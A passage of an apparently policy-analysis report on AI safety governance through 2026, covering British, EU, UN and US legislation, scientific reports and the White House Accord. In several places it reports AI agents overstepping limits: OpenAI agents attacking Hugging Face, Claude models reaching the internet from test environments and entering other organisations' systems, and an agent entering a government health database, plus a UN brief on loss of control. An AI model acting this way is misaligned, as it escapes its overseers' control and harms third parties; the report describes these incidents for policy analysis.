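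Some of the signatories began to write legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Sobel's wording also covered individual AI systems. It defined an emergency by its likely effects, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, so the minister would not have to prove that a system was superintelligent before acting.

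Sobel went further on 8 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, by introducing a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, which notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also create powers to monitor and restrict work leading towards such systems. Members of Congress were pursuing a ban at the same time, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

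Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, asking him to support Sobel's bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. The proposed ban attracted fewer names than ControlAI's milder statement. The government refused to back the bill, but according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

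On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, also called for legislation, mostly on other grounds. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it asked for a new AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers. The full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when an AI system harms them. Ministers could satisfy much of it by regulating the software that employers and public bodies use, without doing much about frontier developers.

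The Commons committee on business and science came closer to what safety advocates wanted. In October it opened an inquiry by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its 18 November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British policy. The government had no legal right to examine models and no power to stop their release. Developers had no duty to report incidents, and the controls on models they used internally were too weak.

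The committee made its case in the government's own terms, citing estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and arguing that people would not adopt AI they did not trust. Narayan had told a parliamentary committee much the same. American advocates had also used this reliability argument, but the committee drew a stronger conclusion from it. It wrote that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release, or that anyone would act if its assessment differed from the developer's.

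### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham gave his answer to MPs on 30 November. The day before, the institute had warned him in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It said that how far the process could go without people was "highly uncertain". Burnham read parts of the letter aloud and published it that afternoon. The exchange appears in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by the MP who chairs the business committee. Byrne claims that Burnham had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report. That is plausible, but Burnham himself cited the institute and his conversations with the heads of AI companies.

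*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the members of the G20, the group of large economies. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree on four points. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

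The four points resemble what advocates had asked for over many years, and the first is about loss of control. But Burnham only asked companies to cooperate with the institute. His statement did not include a frontier AI bill, and Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles before a domestic law. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but he did not mention Sobel's shutdown power.

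There is a reasonable case for this order, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models and a British law would reach them mainly when they sold or ran their models in Britain. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States is a member. In September, Burnham proposed a single set of global principles at the United Nations, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If the United States refuses to sign in 2027, Britain will have spent another year without a law. Parliament could pass one during the talks, which might give other governments something to copy.

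### Who wrote the European code?

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice.

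The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code and let nearly 1,000 people and organisations take part. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that studies catastrophic risk, vice-chaired another group. Some of the AI safety community therefore wrote the drafts and had to answer everyone else's comments, instead of sending comments that officials could ignore, as advocates had done in Washington.

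Advocates outside the drafting groups liked the early results. Shortly after the Paris summit, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the first drafts contained "promising advances". They hoped Britain and the EU might form a bloc that marketed itself on safe AI. Model developers had influence too. The Commission held separate workshops for them, and campaigners complained that this gave them privileged access. The American government urged the Commission to drop the code. In the third draft, the experts kept catastrophic risks on the compulsory list but moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to assess, which angered human rights groups.

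### What the code requires and who signed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, two weeks before Trump's AI Action Plan. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer must write a safety framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept. Before it releases a model, it must assess four kinds of danger, including loss of control, and decide whether the model stays within those limits. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision, and must usually bring in independent evaluators.

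The chapter also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious breach of their own cybersecurity, and ten days to report a death. SB 53's reporting rule is narrower because it counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories.

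The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's fines are far smaller. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers. The Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms.

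The AI Office may also lack the money to investigate several large developers at once. LawAI (2026) observes that the office, CAISI and the British institute each had an annual budget smaller than the pay reportedly offered to one AI researcher.

Europe also began to put AI opportunity first. Companies lobbied to delay the AI Act, and the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that came into force in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on frontier models and the Commission's power to enforce them kept their original dates. The delay therefore set back people worried about discrimination, but not those worried about catastrophe.

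### Did law and expertise work better than persuasion?

Safety measures were best protected when they were already law. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and a minister could rename Britain's AI Safety Institute with an announcement. But opponents of the EU's duties on frontier AI developers would have needed the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments to remove them. Companies that wanted weaker rules had to argue about the wording of the code of practice instead, and technical experts were useful in that debate.

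The British institute preserved the government's knowledge of AI models and its access to them. Burnham's own officials, who had tested the models, warned him about AI that improves itself, and he made their warning public. In the same year, the American administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. But the British institute could not compel companies to act, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grew. If it presses developers too hard, they may give it less access.

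In Britain, persuasion alone has so far produced signatures, debates and draft laws. The result is much the same in Washington, where *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Persuasion can work, though, since the EU's law also began with it. The Future of Life Institute and others had lobbied for years to bring general-purpose models into the AI Act, and in late 2023 they had to overcome resistance from France, Germany and Italy. They won while governments were still worried about the risks, so a law was in place when the mood changed. British ministers made their promise in the same period but did not legislate in time.

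## What did scientific consensus and international forums achieve?

Some advocates wanted a way to keep AI safety on the agenda that did not depend on any one government's interest. A scientific report cannot oblige a minister to act, but when experts from dozens of countries describe a danger together, it is harder to dismiss as one company's marketing, and the finding stays on record after a government loses interest. France, Singapore, India or the United Nations might then lead the discussion if Washington would not.

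### The climate panel as a model

The obvious precedent was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares it with the UN's new AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily call it biased later.

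An IPCC cycle lasts six or seven years, and a report on AI that took as long would describe systems nobody used any more. The main scientific bodies on AI therefore aim to report every year and do not need governments to approve what they write. They can write more frankly than the IPCC, but governments have less of a stake in the result.

The comparison also fails on access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while AI companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models and can withhold it, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's report. The IPCC's findings also feed into negotiations under a climate treaty, but frontier AI has no such treaty. Even a treaty does not guarantee action, since Trump took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in his first term.

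### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report*. Ninety-six experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it to inform the Paris summit and published it on 29 January 2025. Bengio's team issued an update that October and a second edition on 3 February 2026.

More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to advise the experts, who had full discretion over the content. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* points out that they made no specific policy recommendations. That probably made it easier for governments with very different aims to take part,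 but it also meant that a minister could accept every finding without acting on any of them.

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the new edition was meant to inform the AI Impact Summit in India later that month. It was better received there than its predecessor had been in Paris. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a session on 20 February at which Bengio discussed the report with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. Asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that could work on their own for long periods, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

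### Chinese and Western scientists

Senior researchers from China and the West have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines for AI systems, which should not, for example, copy or improve themselves without human approval, or help to build weapons of mass destruction. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, developers would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would stay within these limits. The scientists also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

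In April 2025, Singapore's government took a less contentious approach, bringing together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, to agree on what to study. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. Rivals can share some of this research without losing an advantage, much as competing airlines share what they learn from crashes. The document gave funders a common list of problems but didn't require anyone to fund work on them.

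These meetings kept scientists in contact while official contact was weak. The Biden administration had held AI talks with Chinese officials in Geneva, and Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, counts Biden's efforts among those that fizzled or lost priority under Trump, and treats the Singapore Consensus and Bengio's reports as exceptions to a general retreat.

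### What governments wrote about risk

The retreat is easy to follow in official texts. The table covers the four AI summits and two documents from the G7, a group of large democracies.

| Meeting | How governments described the risks |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", from misuse or from problems of control |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Companies should test for biological threats and for models that copy themselves |
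| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Severe risks from systems that evade human oversight, deceive people or replicate without permission |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information, with a brief acknowledgement of the earlier summits' work on safety |
| G7 statement, June 2025 | Strain on power grids and "exclusion from today's technological revolution" |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Security as a foundation for trust and economic benefits, with voluntary measures led by industry |

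By 2025 the G7 was as worried about missing out on AI as about being harmed by it. Kraus found that the group's *Statement on AI for Prosperity* never uses the word "safety" and mentions neither deepfake fraud nor AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, the G7's 2023 code had been "built heavily upon" companies' promises to the White House. The code therefore lost its most important sponsor when the administration changed.

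Kraus doubts that Trump alone explains the shift. France was planning the Paris summit before his election, and President Macron had a promising French developer, Mistral, to protect. Kraus also suggests that leaders who wanted calmer relations with Washington had a reason to avoid the subject.

The weaker wording left advocates with fewer recent promises to hold governments to, though it removed no legal duties, because none of these texts was binding.

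### The deadline for red lines

Advocates tried to reverse the trend at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy non-profit, were its lead organisers.

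More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Several leading Chinese scientists also signed, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, as did the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. Few other campaigns on AI risk have had such support in both the United States and China.

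The organisers gave examples of possible red lines but did not endorse any. One would bar AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and another would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers called red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states could agree, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to sign but put off the hardest part, deciding exactly what developers may not build and who would check.

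By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement and showed no sign of doing so in the remaining weeks. In a speech on 7 September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed red lines (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification and common safety limits.

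In November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He told the Security Council that this would require shared baselines for frontier systems and shared ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In effect, he proposed a vaguer agreement with a later deadline. He is stepping down after a decade, so he will not be in office to press for it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical, partly for this reason.

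### The UN goes ahead without Washington

The UN's scientific panel is the clearest case of other countries carrying on despite American opposition. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

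On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States had insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to Newsday. The US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

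Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, chair the panel. Two members come from the United States and two from China, though all members serve in a personal capacity. Oweke notes that four members work mainly for big American technology companies, although governments wanted to protect the panel from the industry's influence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The panel wrote that nobody had reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that science could not guarantee that agents would follow instructions. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The panel could not tell governments how to resolve this dilemma because its mandate,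 as CADE explains, is to assess the science and not to prescribe policy.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. He fears that policies based on this definition will leave them out too. The objection has some merit, because a rule must apply to somebody, and a report that describes what "AI systems" do can leave unclear who should have acted differently.

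The panel was blunter in its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief returned the concern at the centre of the Bletchley Declaration to an international document. However, Oweke cautions that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel published this one as an "advance unedited version".

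### The Security Council and the channel with China

Two days after the panel released its brief, France used its month as president of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

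Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the invited speakers' proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, proposed making developers share full records of what their agents do. But he warned against fear-based narratives and thought the greater danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

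The two governments that mattered most disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that the two Chinese developers would also brief the Council, but Xinhua's account mentions neither.

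Trump and Xi then made a small agreement of their own in Washington. Both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Associated Press story in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), calls the Chinese statement light on details. Such a channel may help contain an accident, but it does not limit the AI that either country can build.

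### Did any of this change a government's decision?

Supporters can fairly say that these forums preserved expertise and contacts that would have been slow to rebuild. The General Assembly took almost six months to appoint the panel after creating it. Because the panel already existed in July 2026, it could publish an account of the Hugging Face attack within about two months. Before their governments began a new dialogue, Chinese and American scientists had also spent years working out which dangers both sides recognised.

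Critics can object that none of these documents is binding. The support of 117 countries also matters less in AI than it would in most fields. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Other countries can keep the subject on the agenda, but they cannot slow frontier development much unless the United States or China agrees.

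No public record has emerged to show that the safety reports, the Singapore Consensus or the Red Lines call changed a decision. That would take something like a cabinet paper that gives a document's findings as the reason for a new policy, or a negotiator's account of a clause taken from the document. The evidence would be stronger if the government had reversed its position after reading the document than if it had already agreed. When Andy Burnham proposed his Manchester Compact in November 2026, he cited a letter from Britain's own institute and his talks with company heads.

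The closest thing to evidence that the Beijing statement influenced policy is in Europe. The statement called for developers to prove that their systems were safe, and the EU's code now makes them justify each release of a high-risk frontier model. But Bengio signed the statement and also helped to draft the code, so the idea may have reached the code through him rather than through the document.

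The revival of interest in September 2026 is even weaker evidence. France convened the Security Council just after the panel's brief appeared, but governments had many other reasons to pay attention. On the day of the meeting, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

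## Who shaped Washington's response when concern returned in 2026?

Officials in Washington had started worrying about frontier AI again five months before the Security Council discussed it in September 2026. Whittlestone had advised safety advocates to prepare for a revival of interest, and many had done so. They had draft rules on audits, state laws that Congress could copy, and experience testing models inside AI companies. But they had much less influence over the White House, which acted first.

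### What changed officials' minds

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find well-hidden flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of such flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI dates the administration's change of attitude to this announcement. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) recalls that officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

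In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes similar failures at other companies. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident.

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), their warnings revived bills that had been waiting in Congress.

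Some of these events were also a kind of advocacy. Anthropic chose to publicise what Mythos could do, and the employees publicly raised the alarm. The hacking incidents are better evidence of what events can do without advocacy, because nobody in the safety movement arranged them.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump refused to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May because he feared the United States might lose ground to China, according to an Associated Press report cited in THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). The original draft asked developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days.

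Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about defending computer networks. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to look for software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves.

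Under the scheme for frontier models, government agencies design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government helps select those partners, who can use the model to repair their own systems before criminals have a model as capable. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

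Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. The order does direct the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It is unclear how that would apply to an agent that breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's did a month later.

Since 2023, advocates had wanted the government to test models before release, and the work of CAISI and the British institute had shown that developers would cooperate. But the order provides for testing only of hacking, the ability that Mythos had just demonstrated. The Institute for Progress, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation had all defended government testing in 2025, with biological weapons among the dangers they had in mind. The order does not mention biological weapons, and it leaves out CAISI, the office these groups had worked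 to save. It looks more like a reaction to one model than an attempt to adopt the advocates' programme. Their arguments about rivalry with China may even have hurt them, since Trump gave that rivalry as his reason for rejecting the earlier version.

The order did not make federal policy predictable either. Later in June the Commerce Department used export law to block two of Anthropic's models. On 4 August Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues complained about opaque standards and erratic decisions (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the administration had lost skilled staff and would change course quickly if the president's views shifted.

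### The bills in Congress

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bipartisan bills on AI safety, but none had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

| Bill or draft | Main requirement | Who would oversee it | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | The largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents | A new under secretary of commerce | Introduced in July |
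| Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | Developers design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government can block unsafe models | Still in dispute | Talks stalled |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal programme tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department | Sponsors seeking a vote |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Developers give the government model weights at least 21 days before release | The NSA, with a risk board at the standards institute, NIST | Introduced in July |
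| Lieu and Moran | Powerful models have a "kill switch" | Department of Homeland Security, which could order shutdowns | Introduced |

Three senators negotiated the draft that seemed most likely to pass: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would create a duty of care, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If the government blocked a model, its developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

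California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had contained a similar duty, and New York removed a comparable one from the RAISE Act. It was remarkable to find such a duty in a draft negotiated by Thune, the Senate's Republican leader. He didn't necessarily take it from the states, because a duty of reasonable care is an old idea in American law. Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that he and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress.

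In exchange, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, which Cruz had led the Senate's attempt to suspend in 2025. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding them in return for a weak federal standard. She wanted independent testing, while Republicans stressed that industry should be involved. Klobuchar said developers must work with government experts to test their models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) still described the draft as the most likely route to a law that year. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stopped, and Cruz said he was frustrated that they had no agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

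That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Warner had introduced another AI safety bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, and fine those that did not comply at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reported that he presented the bill as a lesson from years of overseeing the intelligence agencies. That experience would explain why he trusted the NSA with the weights. He was also running for re-election in Virginia,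 where data centres had made AI a major issue. Safety groups may have helped him, but his own career explains much of the bill.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill in 2025, well before Mythos. The incidents of 2026 gave them a new argument for it. In September they wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some informal testing and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

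### How critics changed the House bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with the Great American AI Act, the draft that had lost most of its Democratic support over preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people used the models. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

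The two representatives spent seven weeks collecting comments. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption and strengthened the rules on audits and incident reports. Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His praise appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions from Representative Trahan's office, but several of those quoted there still had objections. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

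This is the best evidence from 2026 that advocates changed a federal text. They published their complaints about a draft, and its sponsors then revised it in the direction the advocates had asked for. The summer's incidents explain little about the audit requirement, because it was already in the June draft. Events probably did help win support. Anton Leicht said the past few weeks had made federal third-party evaluation look like a good way to build expertise outside the executive branch.

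### The coalition letter

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. The signatories included safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of technology. Alex Bores signed as an individual.

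The letter demanded that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine models and how companies develop them, and that federal law be a minimum that states could exceed. It treated protection for whistleblowers and children as important but separate work. It did not say what the standards should contain, which probably helped such different groups agree.

Some of the same kinds of groups had defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, when they were mostly protecting laws on other subjects. In this letter they said that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Advocates had therefore persuaded at least some of their allies to support their main concern as well as the rights of states. ARI had also hardened its position. In its 2025 comments to the White House it had asked for a voluntary channel for reporting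 dangerous behaviour, but now it wanted mandatory duties for companies.

OpenAI also called for mandatory national requirements that September, which sounds like the same demand. It had published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one of the blueprint's three proposals as "reverse federalism", which means writing recent and pending state laws into federal law.

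The difference is who decides what counts as safe. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but let them write it themselves. A national version could be mandatory and still let OpenAI set its own standard. The coalition wanted the government to set the standard and states to remain free to ask for more.

Advocates had made OpenAI's offer possible by getting those state laws passed. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state bills had failed and that modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. Congress could copy those laws with little opposition from the companies and leave the coalition's main demand unmet.

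### The White House Accord

Republican leaders preferred to let the companies act on their own. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that they could "self-police" and that he and Trump would summon their leaders to the White House. Two weeks later six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. It asks each company for four layers of control:

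1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

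The wording about models entering other systems follows closely from the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The use of an outside evaluator predates the summer's failures. Four of the six signatories had taken part in METR's pilot early in the year, so they already knew how such an assessment worked. The rest of the structure resembles how a listed company checks its accounts.

The accord has no penalties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, still advising Trump on AI, congratulated the president because the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". According to the text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Two weeks earlier, Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from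 North Carolina, had suggested a similar sequence, in which the industry would regulate itself and Congress would later write some of its rules into law.

A company that breaks the accord could still get into legal trouble. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, partly over allegedly deceptive promises about safety, and another prosecutor could bring the same kind of claim against a company that breaks a public promise to hire an auditor. But the accord is vague about what an adequate audit involves, so a broken promise would be hard to prove.

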